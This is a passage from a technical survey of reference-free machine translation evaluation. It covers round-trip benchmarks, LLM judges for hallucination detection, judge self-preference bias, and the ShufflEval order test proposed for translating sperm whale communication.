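| Model | Three high-resource chains | Three medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
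| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The drop is large, but a chain has five legs, and an error on any of them can fail the text. If all five legs were equally reliable and failed independently, Gemini's 40 per cent on the South American chain would mean each leg succeeded about 83 per cent of the time. But the first leg, from English into Portuguese, was surely much more reliable than the other four, which all go into or out of Quechua or Guarani. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the chains obscure how well a model handles any single language.

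They also compared round-trip scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.94. The comparison covered only three models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each with and without reasoning. With six entries and no ties, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent entries.

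That agreement is unlikely to be chance, since only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree so well. But the round trips in this comparison went through one language at a time instead of using the chains, and all seven languages were well resourced, such as French, Korean and Russian. LMArena users also rate answers to all kinds of requests. The result supports round trips as a general measure of how well a model writes in major languages, but it provides no evidence about Guarani and little about invented content.

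### Do stable rankings answer the objection?

Skorobogat and colleagues tested the classical objections by sending a separate set of 60 difficult sentences through all eight chains, which gave 480 samples. The sentences contained idioms, words with several meanings, sudden changes of tone, misleading syntax and physical words used for abstract ideas. The average pass rate was 41 per cent, down from 53 per cent on the main test, but the models ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.95). Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that language models largely overcome the objections.

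Back-translation can rank models correctly without identifying which individual translations are unfaithful. Suppose one model translates 90 per cent of texts faithfully and another 70 per cent. If every faithful translation passes a back-translation check, along with a third of the unfaithful ones, the pass rates will be 93 and 80 per cent, which puts the models in the right order. But one in eight of the second model's passing translations will be unfaithful.

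To answer Somers's objection, someone who reads the intermediate languages would have to count how many bad translations still produce good text when translated back. Skorobogat and colleagues report no such count. However, they inspected some translations and found that stronger models often kept awkward or literal wording in later translation steps instead of correcting it, because they followed the instruction to translate faithfully.

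They take this as reassurance that models don't hide errors by repairing them when translating back. This helps in cases like Kim Jong Un, but it makes the "tit for tat" problem worse. If a model translates an idiom literally and then translates the result back just as literally, the original idiom returns and the mistranslation passes the check.

### One language at a time

Burkert and colleagues at RWS, a translation company, published M-GATE in August 2026. Each model translates 100 English sentences into one language and straight back, without chaining translations through other languages, and repeats this for 29 languages. The sentences are always the same, so scores can be compared between languages. The test covers 53 models, many of them with several reasoning settings.

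For almost every sentence, Burkert and colleagues wrote down the meaning that the round-trip translation has to preserve. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then score each round trip from 1 to 5, and the final score is the average. A plain paraphrase can get full marks, so "raining cats and dogs" can acceptably come back as "raining heavily".

They also had three professional linguists score 300 round trips from 12 languages, using the same instructions as the judges. The correlation between the judges' average and the linguists' average was 0.78, and it was no lower for low-resource languages. This is good evidence that the judges can compare two English texts, but it is no evidence about the translations in between, because neither the judges nor the linguists saw them.

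The scores below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are averages over all the models on the 50 hardest sentences:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.89 |
| German | 0.88 |
| French | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.29 |

Languages with more text on the web tend to score higher. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, was 0.86. Maltese scores much higher than its small share would predict, perhaps because the European Union translates so much text into it. The average for the ten lowest-resource languages has risen from 0.33 to 0.51 with newer models, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

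So the long chains don't fully explain the collapse in low-resource languages. An evaluator can also use scores like these to judge how much to trust a model's output in a given language before looking at any translation.

While looking for harder sentences, Burkert and colleagues tried 133 candidates. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived translation and back-translation. Models failed most reliably on passages about two people of the same gender, where only the context shows who did what. A sentence like "she dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed". The loss is easy to miss because the English is still fluent and nothing in it is false.

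The good results for idioms should be treated with caution. In Skorobogat and colleagues' set of difficult sentences, idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35 per cent. That study's longer chains and stricter scoring may explain the difference. But M-GATE can't distinguish a model that conveyed the meaning of "raining cats and dogs" from one that translated it word for word into Finnish and back.

M-GATE is also a weaker test for invented content than its scores make it appear, because all five levels of its scale describe how much of the original meaning survives and none mentions additions. A judge following the scale could give a 5 to a round trip that kept everything and added a false claim. An evaluator who wants to catch hallucinations should ask about additions separately, as Skorobogat and colleagues do.

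### People on the return leg

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, had people rather than a model do the back-translation. They tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate English into Kanuri using a dictionary and either a whole grammar book or just its example sentences. A linguist who didn't know Kanuri also translated into it, using the same dictionary and grammar.

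For every sentence, a native speaker of Kanuri wrote a second translation. Native speakers then translated both versions back into English, working only on sentences they had not seen before. An English speaker who had no part in designing the experiment compared the two back-translations with the original, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer in meaning. There were 506 such comparisons.

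The native translation serves as a control, which the other experiments lack. Both versions go through the same kind of back-translation, so errors at that step should affect them about equally. If the machine's version still loses consistently, the likely cause is its translation into Kanuri. A native speaker can also turn clumsy Kanuri into ordinary English, which evens out differences in style, so the final choice depends mostly on meaning.

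Shaw and colleagues' score is twice the percentage of times the English speaker chose the machine's version, so 100 means the machine's version was indistinguishable from native translation. GPT-4.1 scored 35 on sentences about health and humanitarian aid, whichever materials it had. On general sentences, it scored 21 with the whole grammar and 29 with only the example sentences, while the linguist scored 27. Even on the health and aid sentences, the English speaker chose GPT-4.1's version less than a fifth of the time.

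Some translations failed completely. One source sentence was advice to stay away from a person who is shouting in public. Translated back, GPT-4.1's version read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed". The native version still gave the right advice after back-translation, so the process could preserve this sentence's meaning, and GPT-4.1 had almost certainly written something unrelated.

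Other changes are harder to attribute. A sentence about a toad's camouflage came back as one about frogs when GPT-4.1 had translated it into Kanuri, and as one about a salamander when a native speaker had. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have blamed GPT-4.1 for the wrong animal, but the animal also changed when two native speakers translated the sentence into Kanuri and back.

The control shows only which version is closer, not whether either is faithful. In one case the English speaker preferred the machine's version of a sentence about a man who can't cook, although "he" had come back as "she". The design also requires people who read Kanuri, and an evaluator who can find them could ask them to compare the translation with its source. But translating back has the advantage that a native speaker who has never seen the English cannot read its meaning into a vague translation.

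## Can a language model judge faithfulness without a reference?

An evaluator can give a language model a source and its translation and ask it to identify errors in the translation. A model used this way is called a judge. It needs no training on scored translations, and the evaluator can ask it specifically about invented content, which a QE score combines with every other kind of error. But the judge has to be competent in the source language, and in the languages where models hallucinate most, it may be no more competent than the model that produced the translation.

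### What the judge is asked to do

The simplest way to prompt a model is to ask it for a score. GEMBA, which Yazdani and colleagues used with references, also has a version in which the model sees only the source and the output and scores the translation from 0 to 100. Scores are convenient for ranking translations, but a 70 could mean either clumsy wording or an invented sentence.

In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) had models assign a more specific judgment, a severity label. They gave the models a definition of a hallucinated word and had them count such words to choose one of four labels, from no hallucination to full hallucination.

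Other prompts ask the judge to copy out each faulty passage and give its type and severity. A reviewer can then check the marked words against the source. If the evaluator also wants a score, a program should calculate it from the marked errors. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a paper on translating classical languages, the judge's own total differed from the total calculated from its marked errors on 96.4 per cent of items, by 16 points on average.

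It also helps to ask about faithfulness separately. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 compare six systems' translations into Chinese, with separate questions about faithfulness, fluency and style. One system, ALMA-13B-R, ranked at the top on CometKiwi but second from last for faithfulness, which Gao and colleagues take as a possible sign of hallucination.

All these prompts depend on the judge being competent in both languages. A judge that sees only the output can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is faithful. A judge that understands only one word of the source has little reason to reject a fluent translation built around that word. Judges also seem to use the source less than the prompts require. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which giving judges a reference generally brought their scores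 closer to human scores than giving them the source did. In other experiments it reviews, judges often failed to pick the better of two translations when only the source showed which one it was. Without a reference, a judge that neglects the source has little besides fluency to judge by. This may be why the judge in Paradise and colleagues' experiment gave scores of 90 or more to translations that kept none of the article's meaning.

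### The HalOmi collection

Much of the early evidence about judges comes from HalOmi, the collection behind the three-question rule for hallucinated words. It pairs English with five well-resourced languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). It also pairs Spanish with Yoruba, and covers every pair in both directions.

The translations come from the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. Dale and colleagues wanted hallucinations that the model produced on its own, because detectors ranked differently when hallucinations were provoked by tampering with the network. To get enough of them, they had the model translate ordinary sentences and, where available, noisy comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They picked about a quarter of their sample at random, some with a preference for translations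 that eight metrics rated as suspicious, and the rest from the very worst.

One professional translator labelled each translation and a second reviewed the labels. After cleaning, each translation direction had between 144 and 197 pairs. Each pair had one severity label for hallucination, another for omission, and marks on the words concerned.

Some conclusions from the German–English data did not hold in the collection. The optimal transport detector, which had done well on the German–English data, scored close to chance, as did two-way entailment in the low-resource languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, which builds on SONAR embeddings, matched the best detectors in well-resourced languages and outperformed them in the others, so it became the baseline for language-model judges.

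### The judges of 2024

Benkirane and colleagues tested eight language models on HalOmi, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the best prompt for each model on German–English and used the other 16 directions, with 2,558 pairs, as the test. In the main experiment, the judge only had to answer whether a translation contained a hallucination of any size. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

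$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of hallucinations the judge flagged, and *FN* is the number it missed. *FP* is the number of false alarms, and *TN* is the number of translations without hallucinations that it passed. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 10 of 100 translations contain hallucinations, and a judge catches 8 of them with 8 false alarms. Its MCC is (8×82 − 8×2)/√(16×10×90×84), or 0.58. MCC is useful here because the data are uneven. For Manipuri into English, 72 per cent of the pairs contained a hallucination, so a judge that always answered "hallucination" would be right 72 per cent of the time, but its MCC would count as 0.

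In well-resourced languages, Llama 3 had an average MCC of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for BLASER-QE. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet was the best judge but did only about as well as BLASER-QE. For Yoruba into Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the other methods performed close to chance.

A second experiment asked for severity labels and measured how often a detector ranked the worse of two translations as worse. This reversed the result:

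| Detector | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SONAR embeddings alone | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Command R+ | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

(The table leaves out Claude Opus and Llama 3, because their published scores are identical in every direction and at least one set is presumably a mistake.)

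Neither experiment seems quite fair. BLASER-QE gives a continuous score, whereas a judge with four labels often gives two translations the same label. Command R+ scored 0.04 for English into Manipuri, far below what random labels would score, so the calculation probably counts ties as errors. The yes-or-no experiment may have been unfair to BLASER-QE, whose threshold came from German–English. BLASER-QE missed many more hallucinations than Claude Sonnet did in low-resource languages, as one would expect if the threshold was wrong for them. With a suitable threshold, BLASER-QE may well have been the better detector in those languages.

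### Judges and inference models

The HalluciGen study, *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave judges an easier task. The judge sees a source and two translations and has to pick the one with the hallucination. Each direction had 100 examples, most of them from ACES, with errors such as swapped names, changed numbers and added phrases. The competitor was a much smaller inference model, which chose by comparing how strongly the source entailed each translation. The table gives F1 scores, here a measure that combines precision and recall, and those for the two language models are averages over six English prompts:

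| Direction | Inference model | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| French to English | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| German to English | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The better language model scored higher than the inference model in three of the four directions, but a gap of a few hundredths means little with 100 examples. On paraphrases within English and within Swedish, the inference model scored above both language models' averages. Overall, it did about as well as they did and cost much less to run.

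The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two methods. For German into English, Llama 3 scored 0.60 when the prompt asked which translation was a hallucination, without defining the word, and 0.85 when it asked which was a bad translation. A larger version of Mixtral did worse than the smaller one, largely because it often gave no usable answer, which can't happen with an inference model. For example, it replied that both translations were hallucinations.

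Evaluators rarely have two translations and know that exactly one is false. A judge given a single translation also has to decide how much deviation is too much, which this experiment didn't test.

### A benchmark selected by judges

Leading language models rarely hallucinate when translating the source texts in older collections such as HalOmi. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a new collection, HalloMTBench, built from language models' translations. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated about four million English sentences, divided among 11 well-resourced languages.

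Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then checked the 16 million translations for repetition, untranslated text, the wrong language and additions, using a separate prompt for each fault. If at least two judges found the same fault, the translation went to a team of five linguists. They confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, from 51 in Chinese to 1,025 in Portuguese.

Most of the hallucinations were additions or text in the wrong language, often Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. Text in the wrong language made up 69 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations, and additions made up 69 per cent of Qwen3-Max's. In one addition, an English sentence about getting a Sky Q Mini Box became a Chinese sentence about buying it on Tmall, an online shop.

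Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the same sources again and used the judges to count hallucinations. The rates ran from 33 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 84 per cent for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance. These rates apply only to sentences that had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. In the original run, only about one translation in 3,000 ended up in the benchmark. Two of the three models with the lowest rates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also judges. They may simply be good translators, but the experiment can't rule out that they judged their own translations leniently.

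The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7 per cent of the additions and more than 99.8 per cent of the other types. But Wu and colleagues measured this on the 5,435 hallucinations in the benchmark, all of which the same judges had already flagged. Suppose the 16 million translations contained 5,000 in the wrong language and 5,000 with invented details, and the judges caught 95 per cent of the former and 40 per cent of the latter. The benchmark would then hold 4,750 and 2,000, making invented details look less than half as common as wrong-language output. The judges would still agree with the linguists almost perfectly, because the linguists would never have seen the 3,000 translations the judges missed. A model whose hallucinations were mostly invented details would also get a low hallucination rate, because the same judges are used to measure it.

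The judge probably misses some kinds of error more often than others. The prompt for additions is about "specific factual information", so a judge following it would probably pass a translation that called a sea view breathtaking when the source did not. Vasileva and Sim found that their QE model missed this kind of addition.

To find out how many hallucinations the judges missed, people would have to read a great many of the translations that the judges passed. If they read 1,000 at random and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent (roughly three divided by the number read). Among 16 million translations, that could mean up to 48,000 missed hallucinations, nearly nine times as many as the benchmark contains. HalOmi is much smaller, but its annotators labelled every translation chosen for it, including those picked at random rather than by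 a detector.

### Current models against professional linguists

Newer judges do much better. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts independently mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. They used two of the experts as the standard and scored the third in the same way as the judges. The table shows how many of the standard's errors each evaluator found, what share of its own marks matched the standard, and the cost of one pass over 10,000 translations:

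| Evaluator | All errors found | Marks that matched | Major errors found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| Bilingual without formal translation training | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% | $6,500 |
| GPT-5.4, older GEMBA prompt | 24.6% | 43.0% | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% | $85 |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% | $1,720 |

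The third expert found fewer than half of the errors that the others had marked, so a judge can reach expert level and still miss many errors. But GPT-5.4 reached that level for less than one five-hundredth of the price.

The prompt accounts for much of this, since GPT-5.4 found fewer than half as many errors with the older prompt. The new prompt has short instructions and two worked examples whose errors several linguists had agreed on. In a test with GPT-5.2, examples with less careful annotations gave worse results than no examples.

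In the last row, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each marked errors, and Claude merged the three reports. This worked better than merging three runs of one model, presumably because different models miss different errors.

These figures cover errors of every kind, and Popov and colleagues don't report hallucinations separately. They repeated the test on five more language pairs and found that GPT-5.4 often caught more major errors than a second human annotator did. All five pairs, which include Czech–German and English–Italian, are well resourced.

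### Preference for a model's own output

A model acting as judge may overrate text that resembles its own. When Gao and colleagues included translations by GPT-4o and a Qwen model in a comparison, later versions of the two models chose their own series' translations more often than human annotators did. The bias also appears outside translation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

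Gao and colleagues also found that more than 30 per cent of judgements changed when the two translations swapped places. Popov and colleagues saw no significant effect of order with newer models and a different prompt, so this problem, at least, may be fading.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's output may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's score for its own output with a trusted "gold" judgement of the same text, so that only the excess counts as bias. *MITRA-Swarm* more simply compares two judges. The judge inside its translation system scored the output between 1.9 and 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did, in all 12 versions of the system. The paper attributes the gap to self-preference, but the first judge could score all translations more generously. Ruling that out would require comparing the two judges on translations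 from other systems as well.

A model's bias toward its own output is probably worse in low-resource languages. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) suggests that a model relies on a narrow set of patterns when it writes in these languages, which makes its text easier for the same model to recognise and favour. A model that invented a sentence because it misread the source may also make the same mistake when it judges the translation.

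The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer, or a panel of several judges. Burkert and colleagues used three judges and found little self-preference, most of it in Google's model. But their judges compared only English with English, which requires translating the text out of English and back. A panel can also share a misreading, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

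### When the judge barely knows the language

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews many studies that used language models as judges, and the judges often had low agreement with people. In one study, GPT-4o's quality ratings had a kappa of 0.03 with human ratings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other studies in the review did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

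The most encouraging recent result comes from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three mid-range models translate 15,493 passages into English. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored a sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100, seeing only the Pali and the English. The 300 lowest-scoring translations included about 169 of the 207 with major errors. Embedding distance, disagreement between the three translation models and back-translation were all less effective, and a version of CometKiwi did little better than guessing.

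The main weakness is that the same three models also decided which translations contained major errors, using a published English translation as a reference, so they could have made the same mistake both times. As a check, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand, and the judges' scores were still the best signal. But the published translation is freely available online, so the judges may have learned it in training and drawn on it when scoring, which they couldn't do for a text that nobody has translated.

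The scores were clearly less useful when the judges were about as strong as the translators. Metzger concludes that the judge needs to be stronger than the system it checks, but if the best available model wrote the translation, no stronger judge exists.

As with an encoder, an evaluator can at least test a judge first on a few dozen trusted translation pairs. The evaluator gives some sources the wrong translation, adds a plausible phrase to other translations and leaves the rest unchanged. A judge that accepts the mismatched pairs can't read the language well enough to be useful. One that rejects them but misses the added phrases may still catch wholly invented translations.

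## How can a translation be tested when nobody can read the source?

All the methods so far need a person or program with some knowledge of the source language, and neither exists for sperm whales. Paradise and colleagues work with Project CETI, a group that studies how these whales communicate, and they ask how anyone could tell whether a whale-to-English translator works. They propose ShufflEval, which uses only the English output and tests whether its parts make more sense in their original order than rearranged.

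### Testing the order

ShufflEval adapts the shuffle test, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced in 2008 to measure how coherent a text is. It has three steps:

1. Divide the source into segments, such as paragraphs, sentences or turns in a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, so that the translator can't see the others.
3. Show a judge the translated segments in their original order and in a different one, and ask which version reads more naturally.

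The evaluator repeats the third step with other rearrangements and calculates a loss:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{k!-1}\sum_{\pi\neq\mathrm{Id}}\rho(\pi)$$

Here *k* is the number of translated segments and *π* is a rearrangement of them. The sum covers all *k*! possible orders except the original (Id). *ρ*(*π*) is 1 if the judge prefers the rearranged version and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The loss is therefore the share of rearrangements that the judge prefers to the original, and the score is one minus the loss.

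Suppose a translation has these three segments:

1. A storm damaged the old bridge in March.
2. Engineers closed the bridge for repairs.
3. The bridge reopened in June.

Three paragraphs can be rearranged into five other orders. The judge would probably prefer the original order to most of them, but 3-1-2 could pass for a news report that starts with the latest event. If the judge prefers 3-1-2 to the original and rejects the other four, the loss is 1/5 and the score is 0.8. Six paragraphs have 719 other orders, so for longer texts the evaluator tries only a random sample.

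### Why invented segments score 0.5 on average

A translator that ignores the source may still write fluent paragraphs, but it writes each one independently of the others. It could just as easily have produced them in a different order, so over many texts the judge will prefer the original order about half the time, for a score of 0.5. An average clearly above 0.5 means the translator took something from the source that depends on order.

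The Santali article about the railway line is a good example. Paradise and colleagues had three models translate its first six paragraphs one at a time, and these are the subjects of the results:

| Paragraph | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The railway line in Patna | A famine in Lanka | Forest fires |
| 2 | A plan to turn the line into a road | The International Day of the Disappeared | A Santal revolt against the British |
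| 3 | The building of the line | Ancient beliefs about dreams | Inequality and injustice |
| 4 | Its trains since the 1960s | The borders of a district | Councils of elders |
| 5 | Its route and stations | A flag-raising festival | A thirsty crow and a water pot |
| 6 | Its present neglect | A poor man's money worries | A tiger and a woodcutter |

When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo translated the article one paragraph at a time, they changed the subject with every paragraph. When they translated the whole article at once, each made up one subject and kept to it. GPT-4's text was about the Sarna faith, with headings for the threats to the faith, its protection and its procedures. Such a text would probably read worse with its sections rearranged, so it could get a high score even though GPT-4 invented it. The test therefore works only if the translator can't keep its inventions consistent, which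 means translating each segment in a separate conversation.

Whole articles also mislead a judge that scores only the English. One such judge, which had neither the source nor a reference, gave 90 points or more to articles that GPT-4o-mini had apparently invented, and it rated GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5 overall.

Invented texts score 0.5 only on average, and a single one can score much higher. Suppose a judge ranks all six orders of three invented segments from best to worst. The original order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the text is equally likely to score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. By the same reasoning, an invented article with six paragraphs has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 0.9. A real judge would be less consistent, which would bring such scores closer to 0.5. But over 100 invented articles, the average would have a standard deviation of about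 0.03, so chance alone would hardly ever produce an average of 0.6. ShufflEval is therefore more reliable for testing a translator over many texts than for testing a single translation.

### Small Wikipedias and constructed languages

Paradise and colleagues tried the method on languages for which references exist, to compare its scores with reference-based ones. They took ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias. All the articles dated from after 1 June 2024 and had an English counterpart. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-4 then scored the translations from 0 to 100 against the English pages.

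For each translation, GPT-5 compared the original order with ten random rearrangements. It made every comparison twice, with the two versions swapped, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. On English Wikipedia articles, with no translation involved, GPT-5 told the original order from a rearranged one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. A model's bias towards its own output should matter less here than in ordinary scoring, since both versions contain the same sentences.

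The Wikipedia articles, like most English text, were about human affairs, whereas a translation from whale might not resemble any existing English. To imitate that gap, Paradise and colleagues had GPT-5 construct ten languages for imaginary species. Each speaker of one language, Sidiku, is a single mind spread over up to 64 moving pieces of stone, and the speakers talk through vibrations in the ground. No model had been trained on these languages, so the translators received a description of the language and its speakers, 67,000 to 88,000 characters long. Two of the fifteen models could not accept prompts that long. Each text had 6 to 20 sentences, and each sentence was a segment.

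The table shows how closely ShufflEval followed the scores that used references:

| Correlation | Wikipedia articles | Constructed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Between the average scores of translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Between the average scores of languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Between the scores of single translations | 0.54 | – |

The correlation of 0.54 comes from 1,500 translations, 15 of each article. It is well above zero, but ShufflEval accounts for less than a third of the variation in the reference scores of single translations (0.54 squared is 0.29). Paradise and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation mainly to noise. They tried only ten rearrangements per translation, and GPT-4's own scores may be unreliable. Chance in the order of invented paragraphs presumably adds to the noise.

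The figure of 0.96 also calls for some caution, because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 differ so much in how well they translate Santali that almost any sensible measure would rank them correctly. Ranking several current models of similar quality would be harder. For the constructed languages, GPT-5 also wrote the source texts and references and judged the order, so that test depends heavily on one model.

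### What the order leaves undetected

A low score doesn't prove that a translator has failed. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows that keep calling to each other, "I'm here. Where are you?" Even a perfect translation would score about 0.5, because the calls make equal sense in any order. The same would be true of a phrasebook or a set of unrelated posts.

A high score, on the other hand, may require very little understanding. If each segment began with a higher number than the last, a translator that rendered only those numbers could get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone who looked at the output would notice. But a partial version would be less obvious. GPT-3.5-turbo's invented fourth paragraph and GPT-5's translation of the same paragraph both mention 1974. GPT-3.5-turbo may have picked up the year and made up the rest, as Gemini seems to have done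 with the word "Panama". If enough years came through in a historical article, the invented paragraphs would be in chronological order, which the judge would probably prefer. An evaluator can check for this by deleting the numbers from the output and running the test again.

Small inventions hardly affect the score. In GPT-5's fourth paragraph, the railway minister Jagjivan Ram has two new roads built in 1962–63 because of "the Naga movement". On the English Wikipedia page, he revives the railway line because of its historical importance. Both versions give the same year, so the paragraph belongs in the same place. When GPT-5 translated the whole article at once, it wrote that the minister renewed the line, so translating paragraphs in isolation may cause some errors by removing context.

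Consistent mistranslations are just as hard to detect. If a leaflet has "frog" wherever it should have "fever", its sections still make more sense in their original order.

The experiment used English Wikipedia pages as references, but these are not translations of the articles, so even a perfect translation may get a poor reference score. This is a weakness of the experiment rather than of the test. It should lower the correlations, so ShufflEval may follow translation quality somewhat more closely than the table suggests.

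### Can plausibility identify the right translation?

ShufflEval assumes that sensible English is evidence of a correct translation. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022), examines when this is true. They imagine a learner that has source texts but no translations of them. It considers a large set of possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible overall.

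One of their examples uses three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The learner knows, in English, that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* should mean "shark". *Eog* must then be the salmon that sharks eat, and *bennog* the herring that salmon eat.

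Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this approach works for a simplified language that consists entirely of such facts. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}+\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}$$

Here *n* is the number of things that English can name, *r* is the number that the source language can name, and *m* is the number of source sentences. *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and *α* measures how much the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

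Collecting more sentences reduces the first term but not the second. The second shrinks only if there are more facts about each thing or the languages agree more. If *α* falls by half, each thing needs four times as many facts to compensate. A more complex language therefore needs to have less in common with English.

A second proof makes no assumption about the structure of the source language. It requires that both languages rule out some of the same nonsense, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow, and that the translator is simple compared with the language. Both proofs concern artificial languages, assume that a correct translator is among the candidates, and don't account for the time needed to find it. They also don't show that whale communication is complex enough to translate.

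Goldwasser and colleagues give another example of why it helps to translate the parts separately. A different adversary translates each paragraph, and each tries to mistranslate it without making the whole text implausible. In the correct translation, a speaker has just come back from a reef, and the next paragraph is about sea turtles at the reef. If the first adversary changes the reef to an ocean basin and the second doesn't make the same change, GPT-3 assigns the whole text about 1/10,000 the probability of the correct version.

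If the two coordinate and write "basin" in both places, the text is still about 1,000 times less probable, presumably because sea turtles don't live at the bottom of an ocean basin. ShufflEval would probably miss this consistent error because it compares different orders of one translation, and the version with two basins makes the most sense in its original order. GPT-3's probabilities can be used to compare different translations of the same text, so they can also help detect such an error.

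But a translation could be wrong even if the conversation it produces is perfectly plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Do the animals have to respond?

The biologists Yovel and Rechavi (2023) argue in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* that if an algorithm identifies the context of animal signals without labelled examples, researchers must validate it in controlled experiments that measure how the animals respond. Without these experiments, researchers can't rule out that the algorithm picked up a spurious correlation, since such systems use any information available.

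Their challenge is named after Doctor Dolittle, the fictional doctor who talks to animals. According to the news site ScienceAlert, a system must meet three conditions. It has to use the animal's own signals, use them in a variety of situations, and get a measurable response, as if the animal were communicating with its own kind. A robotic bee already meets the first and third. It performs the dance honeybees use to direct each other to food, and it can lead other bees to a chosen spot. It fails the second because the dance works only for this purpose.

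Paradise and colleagues would rather avoid experiments of this kind because they can harm the animals. Sperm whales broke off their dives when researchers played them the calls of killer whales, and song sparrows that kept hearing predators produced about 40 per cent fewer young. They also argue that experiments are an expensive way to learn at this stage. Suppose *n* experiments would be enough to find the best translator in some set. A learner that only observes, on a smaller budget, will with 99 per cent probability end up with a loss that is higher by no more than

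$$\sqrt{\varepsilon c\left(\frac{3b}{2}+\frac{10}{n}\right)}$$

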